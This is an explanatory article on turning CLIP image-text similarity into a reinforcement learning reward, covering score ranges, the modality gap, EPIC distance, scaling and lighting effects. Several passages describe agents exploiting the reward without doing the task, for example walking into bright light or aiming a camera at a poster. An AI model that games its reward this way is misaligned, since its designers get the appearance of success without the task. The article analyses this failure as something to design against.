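# Turning CLIP image-text similarity into a reward for reinforcement learning

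## CLIP similarity as a reward, and what a usable reward needs

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, a reward function assigns the result a number, called the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent to increase future rewards. For many tasks, writing the reward function is the hard part. CLIP, a model that OpenAI published in 2021, scores how well an image matches a sentence, and several research groups have tried using that score as the reward. A person describes the finished task in a sentence, and the agent receives a higher reward the better the camera image matches it. The unmodified score is a poor reward, though, because it varies within a narrow range and much of that variation is unrelated to the task.

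### Reinforcement learning terms

A state is a full description of the agent's world at one moment; for a simulated robot, that means the position and speed of every joint. The agent chooses an action, the world moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions. Training usually proceeds in episodes. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, defines an episode as ending when the system enters a terminal state, after which a new episode starts from a fresh initial state. Many experimenters instead stop each episode after a fixed number of steps.

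The agent does not maximise the reward of any one step. It maximises the return, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, and at γ = 0.95 a reward 14 steps away counts about half as much as an immediate one. Because the return adds up the discounted rewards from every step, a mediocre state that gives a small reward on each step can be worth more than a goal that gives a reward only once.

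### What CLIP computes

CLIP consists of two neural networks, an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the lists for images and text have the same length. An embedding can be treated as an arrow in a space with hundreds of dimensions. CLIP scales every arrow to length 1, so only the direction matters. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For arrows of length 1, it equals the dot product, which is calculated by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results.

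Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two encoders together on 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. Each training step used 32,768 images and their captions. Training raised the similarity between each image and its own caption and lowered the image's similarity to the other captions in that step. To do this, CLIP divides the similarities by a small number called the temperature and passes them through a softmax, a formula that converts a list of scores into probabilities adding up to 1. The temperature, which is also learned, controls how strongly a small gap in similarity favours one caption over another.

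The same matching lets CLIP classify images without further training. A user supplies a photo and one sentence per category, such as "A photo of a dog", and picks the sentence with the highest similarity to the photo. On ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, Radford and colleagues got 76.2% accuracy this way, matching a ResNet-50 network trained on ImageNet's own 1.28 million labelled pictures. CLIP did much worse at counting objects and at judging the distance to the nearest car. These weaknesses are a problem for rewards, which often depend on exactly where things are.

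### The raw reward

Write s for the embedding of the current camera frame and g for the embedding of the goal prompt, the sentence that describes the state the agent should reach. The raw score is

r = s·g

with no further processing. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used this reward to teach a simulated humanoid poses such as kneeling from single sentences. In their setup the text encoder processes the goal prompt once. The agent then acts, its frames collect in a buffer, the image encoder works through them in batches, and each step receives its dot product as the reward. A standard learning algorithm does the rest, with no changes to the algorithm itself. The cost is low: Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Zero*, report about 5 milliseconds per frame, against about two seconds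 for systems in which a model first writes a caption of the scene.

CLIP similarity is appealing as a reward because a goal can be specified in one sentence, which takes much less work than the established alternatives. One alternative is to write a reward function by hand. Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, give the example of an agent that should build a house in a simulated world. The simulator knows the position of every block, but it is hard to write code that decides from those positions whether the result is a house. An agent meant to pursue thousands of goals would need thousands of such functions. The other alternative is to learn a reward from many judgements of which of two trajectories is better. Koussios, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning*, estimated how many comparisons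 a preference-based method would need to match their fine-tuned CLIP reward on four control tasks. Their estimates ranged from about 670 for the easiest task to about 13,500.

The formula is used well beyond humanoids. The survey *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) describes its use in robotics, web navigation and Minecraft, where researchers first retrained CLIP on gameplay videos. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026), a paper on autonomous driving, gives the formula as the usual definition of a reward from a vision-language model, a model that handles images and text together.

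The wording of the prompt affects how well the agent learns. Baumli and colleagues compared several phrasings when training agents to open apps on an Android phone, and "Screenshot of [TASK] on Android" produced better agents than "Open [TASK]". They guess that this is because CLIP learned from captions, which describe what is in a picture and rarely give orders. Zhang and colleagues likewise settled on descriptions of the end state, such as "The cabinet drawer is fully open". A goal prompt therefore describes a condition that is visible in a single frame.

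### Four example frames

The following numbers are invented. They describe one small case on which the raw score and every repair to it can do the same arithmetic. The task is to kneel, and there are three prompts:

- goal prompt g: "a humanoid robot kneeling"
- baseline prompt b, which describes the scene without the goal: "a humanoid robot"
- negative prompt n, which describes a different outcome: "a humanoid robot standing"

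The similarity between the goal and baseline prompts is g·b = 0.90. Four frames have these scores:

| Frame | What it shows | s·g | s·b | s·n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | standing | 0.240 | 0.262 | 0.270 |
| B | half-crouched | 0.252 | 0.260 | 0.262 |
| C | kneeling | 0.275 | 0.262 | 0.248 |
| D | lying down, under brighter light | 0.268 | 0.282 | 0.284 |

The raw score is the s·g column. It correctly ranks the kneeling frame highest, but it scores D, where the robot is lying on a brightly lit floor, 0.016 higher than B, where the robot is half-crouched and on its way to kneeling.

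All the numbers are also close together. The goal and baseline prompts are about 26 degrees apart, but every frame is more than 73 degrees from every prompt. Real CLIP scores show the same pattern because of the modality gap, meaning that image and text embeddings "occupy separate cones" (*ReCAST*, 2026).

If the rewards for two behaviors differ by a small proportion at each step, their returns do too. With episodes of 100 steps and γ = 0.95, the settings Rocamonde and colleagues used for their humanoid, a robot that kneels for the whole episode gets a return of 5.47. One that lies in the bright light the whole time gets 5.33, or 97% as much, and one that stands still gets 4.77.

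### A checklist for the reward

The frames show some of what can go wrong. A reward that an agent can learn a task from has to meet four conditions:

- Correct ranking: states closer to the goal score higher.
- Signal above noise: progress on the task moves the score more than lighting, background or camera angle do.
- Suitable scale and zero point: the size and sign of the numbers fit the learning algorithm and the way episodes end.
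- Resistance to exploitation: the agent cannot collect the reward without doing the task.

Zhang and colleagues tested ranking directly, without training an agent. They took frames from successful runs of five simulated robot tasks, at known stages of completion from 0% to 100%, and checked whether the score rose from each stage to the next. A CLIP score with a penalty for resembling the starting frame rose in 72% of these transitions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. An agent trained on this score would therefore go unrewarded or be penalized for more than a quarter of these steps forward.

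A score can peak in the right place and still be too noisy to learn from. In MountainCar, a standard task, an underpowered car has to reach the top of a hill. With the plain default graphics, Rocamonde and colleagues found that the raw score peaked at roughly the correct spot, but the curve leading there was badly shaped, and their agents failed. Agents succeeded after the researchers added realistic textures to the car and the mountain. Koussios and colleagues, who call such rewards "noisy and unreliable", suspect that the problem is more often brittleness than a failure to understand the scene. For example, a pole leaning 15 degrees to the left and one leaning 15 degrees to the right are equally far from upright, but a raw CLIP score may still differ between them. Multiplying the reward by ten doesn't help, because it also multiplies the noise by ten.

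Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number changes their scale but never changes which policy is best. Adding a constant, which shifts their zero point, doesn't change the best policy either if every episode has the same length. It can if the agent is able to end an episode. Suppose that kneeling ends the episode. A robot that kneels at once collects 0.275, while a robot that stands for 100 steps collects 4.77, so the best policy is never to kneel. If someone subtracts 0.3 from every score, all rewards become negative and the best policy is to end the episode as soon as possible, even by falling if a fall will end it. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls these two tendencies survival bias and termination bias. Rocamonde and colleagues met the problem in CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart and the episode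 normally ends when the pole drops. Under that rule, any positive reward, even a meaningless one, teaches the agent to balance. They removed the rule so that success would depend on CLIP.

The size of the reward matters in practice because some algorithms weigh it against other terms. Soft Actor-Critic, which Rocamonde and colleagues used for MountainCar and the humanoid, adds a bonus for acting unpredictably so that the agent keeps exploring. In MountainCar, they fixed the weight of this bonus at 0.1 per unit of randomness (entropy). CLIP similarity differs by only 0.035 between the standing and kneeling example frames. Their MountainCar agents still learned, so a small reward doesn't necessarily prevent learning, but a weight tuned for one reward can be quite wrong for another.

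The evidence on exploitation is mixed. In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied false positive rewards, which are given for trajectories that do not satisfy the instruction. They took matching pairs of trajectory and instruction and made them mismatch by reversing the trajectory, negating the instruction or swapping the order of two subtasks. The similarity scores stayed high. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, their agents settled on the easiest actions that were rewarded, such as walking in some direction, and skipped the harder, well-timed moves the instructions called for. Agents with similarity rewards often did worse than agents that received only an exploration bonus. The researchers also built artificial rewards with one type of error each, and found that rewarding failures hurt the final score more than failing to reward successes.

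In Baumli and colleagues' experiments, the CLIP reward was always somewhat higher than the true reward, but the two rose together, and the true reward never fell while the CLIP reward kept rising within the training budget. *VLM-RM* (Lindner, Tan and colleagues, 2023), a plain-language account of the humanoid work, mentions behaviour that looked like exploitation in early trials with small CLIP models but disappeared with larger ones. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the disagreement with Huang and colleagues. They used long games with many subtasks in a fixed order, which give an agent many chances to be rewarded for the wrong thing, and they scored whole stretches of behaviour as well as single frames. Baumli and colleagues used shorter tasks, such as finding an object or opening an app, where success is visible in one image. Longer training runs could still reveal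 exploits that shorter ones missed.

### Measuring reward quality with EPIC distance

Testing a reward by training an agent on it is slow, and if the agent fails, it is unclear whether the reward or the learning algorithm is at fault. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) proposed comparing two reward functions directly. Its measure, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), disregards differences that cannot change which policy is best, such as positive scaling and potential shaping. Potential shaping gives each state a number Φ, its potential, and adds γΦ(new state) − Φ(old state) to the reward at each step. Over a long trajectory these additions cancel, except for a term that depends only on where the agent started.

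EPIC first strips out any potential shaping. For a step from state x to state x′ by action a, the stripped or "canonical" reward is

canon R(x, a, x′) = R(x, a, x′) + E[γR(x′, U, X′) − R(x, U, X′) − γR(X, U, X′)]

where E denotes an average over randomly drawn states X and X′ and a randomly drawn action U. The distance between two reward functions is then

EPIC(R₁, R₂) = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

where ρ is the Pearson correlation between canon R₁ and canon R₂ over some chosen collection of steps. Perfect agreement gives 0, no correlation gives about 0.71, and perfect disagreement gives 1.

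For tasks like kneeling, most of this machinery drops out. The true reward is simply a label, 1 if the robot is kneeling and 0 if it is not. Both the label and the CLIP score depend only on the state the agent arrives in, so the canonical reward becomes

R(x′) + γE[R(X′)] − E[R(X′)] − γE[R(X′)] = R(x′) − E[R(X′)]

which is the original reward minus a constant. Correlation ignores constants. EPIC distance therefore needs nothing more than the ordinary correlation between the scores of a set of frames and a person's success labels for them. Rocamonde and colleagues work it out further. If a fraction p of the frames show success and the scores have standard deviation σ, then

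ρ = (√(p(1 − p)) / σ) × (mean score of success frames − mean score of the other frames)

A good reward separates the two groups by a wide gap compared with the overall spread of its scores.

In the example, only C is a success, so p = 1/4. The gap between the means is 0.275 − 0.253 = 0.022 and σ is 0.0137, so ρ = 0.69 and the EPIC distance is 0.40. Koussios and colleagues measured distances of 0.43 in CartPole and 0.30 for a robot hand turning a cube, using CLIP models that they had already partly trained on the true reward. Their fine-tuning reduced these to 0.28 and 0.26.

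The choice of frames strongly affects the result. Removing frame D from the example lowers the distance from 0.40 to 0.17, although the reward function is the same. For the humanoid, Rocamonde and colleagues drew their frames from saved stages of their best training run, and one of the researchers labelled them. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) raises a related objection, that EPIC's stripping step evaluates a learned reward on transitions unlike any in its training data, where its values may be wrong. For goal-based tasks, the stripping only subtracts a constant, so that objection is no longer a concern, but the choice of frames remains the weak point.

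EPIC distance tests two of the checklist's four conditions, ranking and noise, and only on the frames collected. It ignores scale and zero point by design, so a robot trained on a reward at distance 0 from the true one can still learn to stand indefinitely if kneeling ends the episode. It can also miss exploitation, because an agent in training may find states that no labelled set contains. Gleave and colleagues proved that a small distance limits how much return an agent can lose by training on the wrong reward, but their limit contains the factor 16/(1 − γ), which is 320 at γ = 0.95, so it is informative only for very small distances. In practice, the measure works better for comparing rewards than for predicting success. Across the CLIP models that Rocamonde and colleagues tried on kneeling, the distance shrank steadily with model size, while the agents' success rate was 0% for every model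 except the largest, where it was 100%.

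## Why raw similarity scores fall in a narrow band

The raw scores in the kneeling example lie between 0.240 and 0.275. Real CLIP scores bunch together similarly, mostly because of how OpenAI trained the model. This bunching harms a reward less than you might expect from such small numbers.

### Measured ranges

Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, proposed CLIP similarity as a way to grade image captions. They used ViT-B/32, one of the smaller versions of CLIP, on four collections of images and captions. They never saw a negative cosine, and the values generally ran from about 0 to about 0.4. Their metric stretches this range:

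CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cosine, 0)

The stated reason for multiplying by 2.5 is to make scores easier to compare with other caption metrics, which run from roughly 0 to 1. The multiplication doesn't change which caption ranks higher, and a cosine above 0.4 still gives a score above 1. Hessel and colleagues warn that the factor fits only ViT-B/32, since larger models may have a different range. *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) still uses the same formula and gives its theoretical range as 0 to 2.5.

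In *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026) trained the ViT-B/16 version further on COCO, a standard collection of captioned everyday photos, and reported a distance of 1.38 between images and their own captions. If that is a squared distance, as is usual for this measure, the average cosine of a matching pair is 0.31, because the squared distance between two arrows of length 1 is 2 − 2 × cosine.

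For non-matching pairs, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, give three useful figures, also for COCO. Two images had an average cosine of 0.47, two captions had an average of 0.51, and the average image embedding lay 0.82 from the average caption embedding. These are related by

0.82² = 0.47 + 0.51 − 2 × (average image-caption cosine)

which puts a photo and a randomly chosen caption at about 0.15, provided all three figures describe the same embeddings. The right caption therefore beats a random one by roughly 0.16, and two unrelated photos are more similar to each other than a photo is to its own caption.

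The band is probably narrower still for a robot in a simulator, where every frame shows the same floor and body. *On the Cone Effect and Modality Gap in Medical Vision–Language Embeddings* (Restrepo, Martins et al., 2026) reports how tightly CLIP's image embeddings cluster in different datasets. Its figures imply an average cosine of 0.48 between two everyday photos and 0.97 between two photographs of retinas. If the differences between images point in directions unrelated to the prompt, the scores of two everyday photos typically differ by 0.045 in ViT-B/32's 512 dimensions, and those of two retinal photos by 0.010.

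Small differences in score can still be informative. Hessel and colleagues used CLIP to compare true captions with copies containing one plausible but wrong noun, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle". CLIP scored the true caption higher 87% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### How the training loss produces small differences

CLIP's training loss, the number that training tries to make small, depends only on differences between scores. For one image, write a for the similarity to its own caption and aⱼ for the similarity to each wrong caption in the batch. With temperature τ, the loss is

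loss = −log [exp(a/τ) / (exp(a/τ) + Σ exp(aⱼ/τ))] = log [1 + Σ exp(−(a − aⱼ)/τ)]

The second form of the loss contains only the gaps a − aⱼ, so adding 0.5 to every score leaves the loss unchanged. A right caption at 0.30 with wrong ones at 0.15 gives the same loss as a right caption at 0.95 with wrong ones at 0.80. The loss therefore does not push the score of a perfect match towards 1.

The temperature then determines how large the gaps need to be. CLIP's starts at 0.07 and settles at 0.01 during training. At 0.01, a gap of 0.03 becomes a factor of e³, or about 20, so the right caption already gets 95% of the probability against a single rival. Against a full batch of 32,767 wrong captions with equal scores, it needs a gap of

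0.01 × ln(99 × 32,767) = 0.15

to get 99%. This is very close to the difference of 0.16 estimated above. At the starting temperature of 0.07 the same calculation gives 1.05, more than the whole distance from 0 to 1.

Mistakes add a further pressure to keep the band narrow. Some wrong captions will always outscore the right one, for instance when two photos in a batch show nearly the same scene. Mager and colleagues show that at low temperature the loss for such an image is approximately

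(highest wrong score − right score) / τ

When a wrong caption scores 0.03 higher than the correct one, the loss is about 3. Moving all the scores halfway towards their average cuts that gap to 0.015 and the loss to about 1.5, without changing the ranking. For images that the model already ranks correctly, the loss barely changes as long as the gaps remain many times larger than τ.

Temperature has a large effect on the scores. When Mager and colleagues raised it to 0.70 while training on COCO, the reported distance between matching pairs fell from 1.38 to 0.16, which corresponds to a rise in average cosine from 0.31 to 0.92. ImageNet accuracy fell from 51.9% to 15.5%. Higher scores therefore don't mean a better model, and the low temperature that compresses the scores also helps CLIP tell similar things apart.

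### Why images and captions occupy separate regions

The modality gap puts a ceiling on the scores as well. The average squared distance between matching pairs can't be smaller than the squared distance between the average image and the average caption. With the COCO figure of 0.82, the average cosine of a matching pair is at most

1 − 0.82²/2 = 0.66

however well the captions fit. Researchers disagree about where the gap comes from.

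Liang and colleagues trace the gap between image and text embeddings first to the networks' random starting weights. An untrained network maps all its inputs into a narrow cone. In an untrained ResNet, for example, pairs of image embeddings have an average cosine similarity of 0.99. Different random weights produce different cones, so CLIP's two encoders start with separate ones. To test how much this matters, the researchers trained one model from the usual start and another whose text embeddings they had first rotated onto the image embeddings. The gap grew from 1.19 to 1.30 in the normal model and from 0.04 to 0.75 in the rotated one, so training created a gap even where there had been almost none.

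The loss may therefore be a second cause. Liang and colleagues manually moved the image and text embeddings of a trained CLIP model closer together, which raised the loss at CLIP's own temperature but lowered it at higher temperatures. Mager and colleagues found the same dependence on temperature with two encoders that started with identical weights and were trained only on handwritten digits. At a temperature of 0.01, a simple classifier identified which encoder had produced an embedding with 100% accuracy, but at high temperatures it did no better than chance.

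Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe (2024), in *It's Not a Modality Gap*, also removed the other possible causes of the gap. They gave two image encoders the same 2,048 photos, so there was only one kind of input and no mismatched pairs, and they aligned the embeddings before training. After training, the two sets of embeddings were perfectly separable. The paper concludes that the loss itself creates the gap. The experiment shows that the loss can create a gap, but the distance between the two averages was only 0.06, compared with 0.66 on the same measure for a CLIP model trained on real captions, so something else must account for most of the distance in CLIP.

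Missing information in captions is a good candidate. A photo contains far more than its caption mentions, and the image encoder has no way of knowing which details the caption will include. Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024), in *Two Effects, One Trigger*, tested this with digits that varied in thickness, size, colour and other features. They left the images alone and changed how many features each caption listed. The gap shrank as the captions became more complete, and when the captions listed everything, training closed even a large initial gap. On 12 million real image-caption pairs, cutting away half or three-quarters of each caption made the gap larger. (The same imbalance teaches CLIP to favour objects over their attributes.)

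They also suggest that the gap helps the model represent uncertainty about which caption belongs to which image. Incomplete captions increase this uncertainty, and the model can represent it either by raising the temperature or by moving images and texts apart. When the researchers froze the temperature and switched to shorter captions, the gap grew much more than it did with an adjustable temperature.

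In *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, Yi, Douady and Chen (2025) attribute the gap to images and texts collapsing into different subspaces, rather than to the cones or the loss. In such a collapse, each kind of embedding leaves some of the available dimensions unused, and the unused dimensions differ between the two kinds. They prove that, with unlimited data and no such collapse, the gap disappears when the loss is at its minimum, even if each kind of embedding has to stay in a cone. With the collapse, the gap shrinks no further than the smallest possible angle between the two subspaces. Measurements on CLIP show this collapse.

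These results conflict less than the papers' conclusions do. The proof describes a perfect optimum that real training doesn't reach. The analysis by Mager and colleagues explains what happens when training falls short of that optimum and the model can't avoid some ranking errors. Incomplete captions guarantee many such errors. Random starting weights look like the weakest explanation, since a gap appears even without separate cones and can disappear when they are present. It is still unclear why the two encoders collapse into different subspaces.

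### Closing the gap after training

Subtracting the gap from a trained model raises the scores but usually doesn't make CLIP more accurate. Yi and colleagues compared three methods on image classification with ViT-B/32. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are tests with 10 and 100 categories of small pictures. The angle in brackets is the remaining gap between the average image and the average text.

| Treatment | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
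|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% (75°) | 65.2% (74°) | 63.3% (71°) |
| Shift the embeddings together | 81.0% (7°) | 54.5% (31°) | 60.4% (52°) |
| Delete the dimensions that differ most | 14.9% (73°) | 6.4% (73°) | 49.5% (70°) |
| Keep only directions that images and texts share | 86.4% (5°) | 64.5% (30°) | 62.5% (50°) |

Even the best method lost a little accuracy. Liang and colleagues got small improvements by choosing the best shift for each task, but the best direction varied. A smaller gap raised accuracy on satellite photos from 54.1% to 56.5%, while a larger gap raised it on CIFAR-10 from 90.1% to 90.8%. A simple shift can't do more partly because images and texts have different neighbours. Schrodi and colleagues ranked categories by similarity, once using images and once using texts, and on most of their datasets the two rankings disagreed about half the time, as random orderings would.

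Restrepo and colleagues had better results with medical and everyday images. Moderate shifts consistently helped, although closing the gap completely sometimes did slightly worse. But they trained a new classifier on the image and text embeddings together, whereas a CLIP reward uses cosine similarity directly.

For a reward there is a more basic objection to shifting. Let Δ be the average image embedding minus the average text embedding, and move every frame by λΔ towards the texts:

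(s − λΔ)·g = s·g − λΔ·g

The last term is the same for every frame. The shift just adds a constant to the reward, apart from a small distortion when the embeddings are scaled back to length 1. Classification is different because it compares many texts on one image, and Δ·g varies from text to text. Moving the goal prompt towards the images is worse:

s·(g + λΔ) = s·g + λ(s·Δ)

The extra term changes from frame to frame but is the same for every goal, so it can't contain information specific to kneeling.

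Changing the training works better than correcting a finished model. Mager and colleagues replaced 1% of the usual image-text comparisons with comparisons between two images or two texts. This cut the gap from 0.88 to 0.12 and raised ImageNet accuracy from 51.9% to 54.0%. Replacing half the comparisons cut the gap to 0.05 but lowered accuracy to 46.3%.

### Scaling and shifting the reward

In theory, the narrow band doesn't handicap a learning agent. Multiplying every score by the same positive constant, as CLIPScore does to stretch the range, would leave the best policy unchanged.

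Adding a constant k to each reward adds

k(1 + γ + … + γᵀ⁻¹) = k(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ)

to the return of an episode with T steps. The sum differs between policies only if the agent can influence T, which is how survival bias and termination bias arise.

Raw CLIP scores contain a large constant of this kind, and its effect grows with the discount factor. Suppose again that kneeling ends the episode, but with γ = 0.99 instead of 0.95. A robot that stays half-crouched for ever collects 0.252 per step, which is worth

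0.252 / (1 − 0.99) = 25.2

while a robot that kneels collects 0.275 once. Avoiding the goal pays about 92 times as much as reaching it.

Subtracting a constant from every score can fix this in principle, but because the band is so narrow, the constant must be almost exactly right. Suppose the robot starts half-crouched and needs 20 more steps at that score before it kneels. It can also fall over immediately, which ends the episode with frame D's score of 0.268. If the constant is below 0.2518, the best policy is to stay half-crouched forever. If it is above 0.2522, each step lowers the total reward so much that falling over at once is best. Kneeling is the best policy only between those two values, a window 0.0004 wide that no one could find in advance for a real task.

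Removing the agent's control over the episode's length is much safer. If the episode continues after the robot kneels, kneeling for ever is worth 27.5, compared with 25.2 for hovering. If the simulator has to stop at the goal, the experimenter can get the same result by setting the final reward to 0.275/(1 − 0.99), the value of receiving the final score for ever. A fall that ends the episode needs the same treatment, and frame D would then be worth 26.8, less than kneeling but still more than the half-crouch. That remaining error comes from CLIP's ranking, which no constant will correct.

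### Practical problems with small differences

The theory assumes the agent can calculate returns exactly. In practice it estimates them from noisy samples, so a small signal is a problem unless the noise is equally small. Standing and half-crouching differ by 0.012 in the example. Suppose the score also varies randomly from frame to frame with a standard deviation of 0.02. It would then take about 22 independent frames of each pose for their averages to differ by two standard errors. Consecutive frames are not independent because they share lighting and camera angle, so a real agent would need more.

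The large constant also causes a problem for the many algorithms that train a second network, the critic, to predict the return. At γ = 0.99, a robot that stands forever has a return of 24, and half-crouching for one step instead adds 0.012. A 1% error in the critic's prediction is 0.24, or 20 times the difference between the two behaviors. If all episodes have the same length, subtracting about 0.24 from every score removes most of this problem without changing the best policy.

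Scale matters again when the agent receives something besides the CLIP score, such as Soft Actor-Critic's bonus for unpredictable behaviour. If the bonus has weight α, the algorithm's ideal policy chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q is the expected return after that action, including future bonuses. At α = 0.1, the fixed weight that Rocamonde and colleagues used in MountainCar, the policy chooses the better of two actions only 59% of the time if their returns differ by 0.035. If the advantage lasts for ten steps, the difference is close to 0.35 and the probability rises to about 97%, which helps explain how agents can learn from such small rewards. Multiplying the reward by ten has the same effect on this policy as dividing α by ten. Versions that adjust α automatically depend much less on the reward's scale.

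A similar scaling problem arises when the CLIP reward is added to a reward from the simulator. If the robot also receives between 0 and 1 per step for keeping its balance, the CLIP scores would have to be multiplied by about 29 to give the two rewards equal ranges, because the scores for standing and kneeling differ by only 0.035. Multiplying by 4, which raises a typical score of 0.25 to 1, would give the CLIP reward a range of only 0.14, a seventh of the balance reward's. *ReCAST* reviews research in which adding several rewards and then normalising the total produced nearly identical training signals. Normalising each reward separately before adding them solved this.

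Scores for different prompts are also hard to compare. "A humanoid robot" scores 0.260 to 0.262 on the first three example frames, whatever the pose. For "a humanoid robot kneeling", a score of 0.262 would be almost halfway between the scores of the half-crouched and kneeling frames. An agent that learns many tasks from raw scores would therefore receive higher rewards for some prompts than for others, regardless of how well it did. A softmax over several prompts can restore some of the contrast, but the result depends on which prompts are included.

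Scores from different versions of CLIP also can't be compared directly. When Fahim and colleagues reduced the embeddings to 128 dimensions and fine-tuned the model on COCO at CLIP's usual temperature, matching pairs had an average cosine of 0.59, nearly twice the 0.31 estimated above for a 512-dimensional version. For *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance*, Char, Domingo-Enrich and Balestriero (2026) trained 30 combinations of image and text encoders and found that larger text encoders tended to place matching images and captions further apart. A success threshold of 0.27, or a constant subtracted to centre the reward, therefore has to be set again whenever the model changes.

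## The part of the score that does not depend on the task

In the kneeling example, frame D (lying down in bright light) scores 0.268 and frame B (half-crouched) scores 0.252. Shifting or stretching the scale does not change that order. The problem is that part of each score comes from things unrelated to kneeling, and that part differs between the two frames.

### Three parts of a frame embedding

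Take a large set of frames from one environment, in which every pose appears under the same mix of lighting, camera angles and backgrounds. Each frame's embedding is then a sum of three arrows:

s = c + p + v

- c is the average embedding of all the frames. It contains what they share, such as the robot's body, the floor and the style of the graphics.
- p is the average embedding of the frames at one stage of the task, minus c. It varies only with task progress, which for kneeling means the pose.
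- v is the remainder, s − c − p. It varies with lighting, viewpoint, background and whatever other objects are visible.

The dot product with the goal prompt splits the score in the same way:

s·g = c·g + p·g + v·g

The task-irrelevant component of the score is c·g + v·g. The first term is the same for every frame, so it only adds a constant. The second can reorder states. For two frames, the difference in score is

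(p₁ − p₂)·g + (v₁ − v₂)·g

and the ranking by pose flips whenever the second term is larger than the first and has the opposite sign. (CLIP can also misjudge the poses themselves, so that p·g falls as the robot gets closer to kneeling. That is a separate fault, and steadier lighting won't cure it.)

Since v averages to zero at each stage of the task, the variance of the score is the variance of p·g plus the variance of v·g. The share that comes from v·g, written f below, measures how much of the score's variation is irrelevant to the task. The conditions need to be evenly mixed because, if the robot only ever lies down in bright light, the averaging treats the brightness as part of the pose.

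The split always holds because v includes whatever is left over, but it is cleanest when a change of lighting has the same effect on every pose. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, tested how well image embeddings can be described as sums of separate parts for features such as shape, size and colour. In CLIP and similar models, such sums explained about 40–60% of the variation that mattered for recognising the features, compared with 12–42% for a random baseline. The directions for different features were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine of about 0.1. The embeddings therefore do contain separate parts, but a good deal still depends on how the features are combined, so a lighting correction measured on a standing robot may not fit a kneeling one.

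### Frame D and the bright light

Frame D scores 0.016 higher than frame B on "a humanoid robot kneeling", 0.022 higher on "a humanoid robot" and 0.022 higher on "a humanoid robot standing", even though the robot in D is not standing. Because the score rises for all three prompts, the increase for kneeling is not evidence that the robot is kneeling.

Suppose that the bright light adds 0.021 to every score, whatever the pose. The goal scores for all four poses are then:

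| Pose | Normal light | Bright light |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | 0.240 (A) | 0.261 |
| Half-crouched | 0.252 (B) | 0.273 |
| Lying down | 0.247 | 0.268 (D) |
| Kneeling | 0.275 (C) | 0.296 |

The constant c·g is 0.264, the average of the eight scores. Frame D scores 0.264 − 0.0065 for the pose + 0.0105 for the light, which is 0.268. Frame B scores 0.264 − 0.0015 for the pose − 0.0105 for the light, which is 0.252. Under the same light, B would score 0.005 higher than D.

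Lighting accounts for 39% of the variance in this table, and stretching the scores does not change that share. The narrow range of the scores is therefore a separate defect. A reward with f = 0 would rank every pose as well as CLIP can, even if its range were tiny. A reward can also fill the whole range from 0 to 1 and still vary mostly with lighting.

The effect on EPIC distance is easy to work out. If the irrelevant part is unrelated to success, the correlation with the success labels becomes

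ρ = (correlation using pose alone) × √(1 − f)

For the four frames in normal light, the correlation is 0.95 and the EPIC distance is 0.16. For all eight frames, the correlation falls to 0.74 and the distance rises to 0.36.

Scenery can also lower a score even when it is unrelated to the goal prompt. CLIP scales every embedding to length 1, so when scenery adds a component to an image's embedding, the other components shrink. In *MARVL*, a paper on rewards for robot arms, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) analyse background clutter whose component is at right angles to the prompt embedding. If that component is 0.3 times as long as the rest of the image embedding, the score is divided by √(1 + 0.3²) = 1.044, and a kneeling robot's score drops from 0.275 to 0.263. That loss is about as large as the gain from standing to half-crouched, so the reward can fall while the robot makes progress.

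### Irrelevant variation that the agent controls

If the light flickers at random, it adds the same amount on average to every policy's return, so the best policy stays the same and the agent only needs more samples to find it. If the agent's own actions change the light, averaging no longer helps, because those actions repeatably produce the extra reward.

In the table, a standing robot gains 0.021 per step by walking into the light and only 0.012 by half-crouching, so a learning algorithm will probably discover the light first. This does no lasting harm if the robot can also kneel there, since kneeling in the light has the highest score. But if there is no room to kneel under the lamp, the robot has to give up 0.261 per step and pass through 0.240 (standing) and 0.252 (half-crouching) to reach 0.275 (kneeling). An agent that explores in small steps may never leave the lamp.

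Letting the agent control the camera is worse, because one movement changes the viewpoint, the background, the apparent size of objects and which ones are visible. A robot with a camera on its wrist could in principle collect its reward by pointing the camera at a poster of a kneeling robot. Even with a fixed camera, an agent can change the image by walking closer, turning away or blocking part of the background with its body.

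### Textures and camera angles in the 2023 experiments

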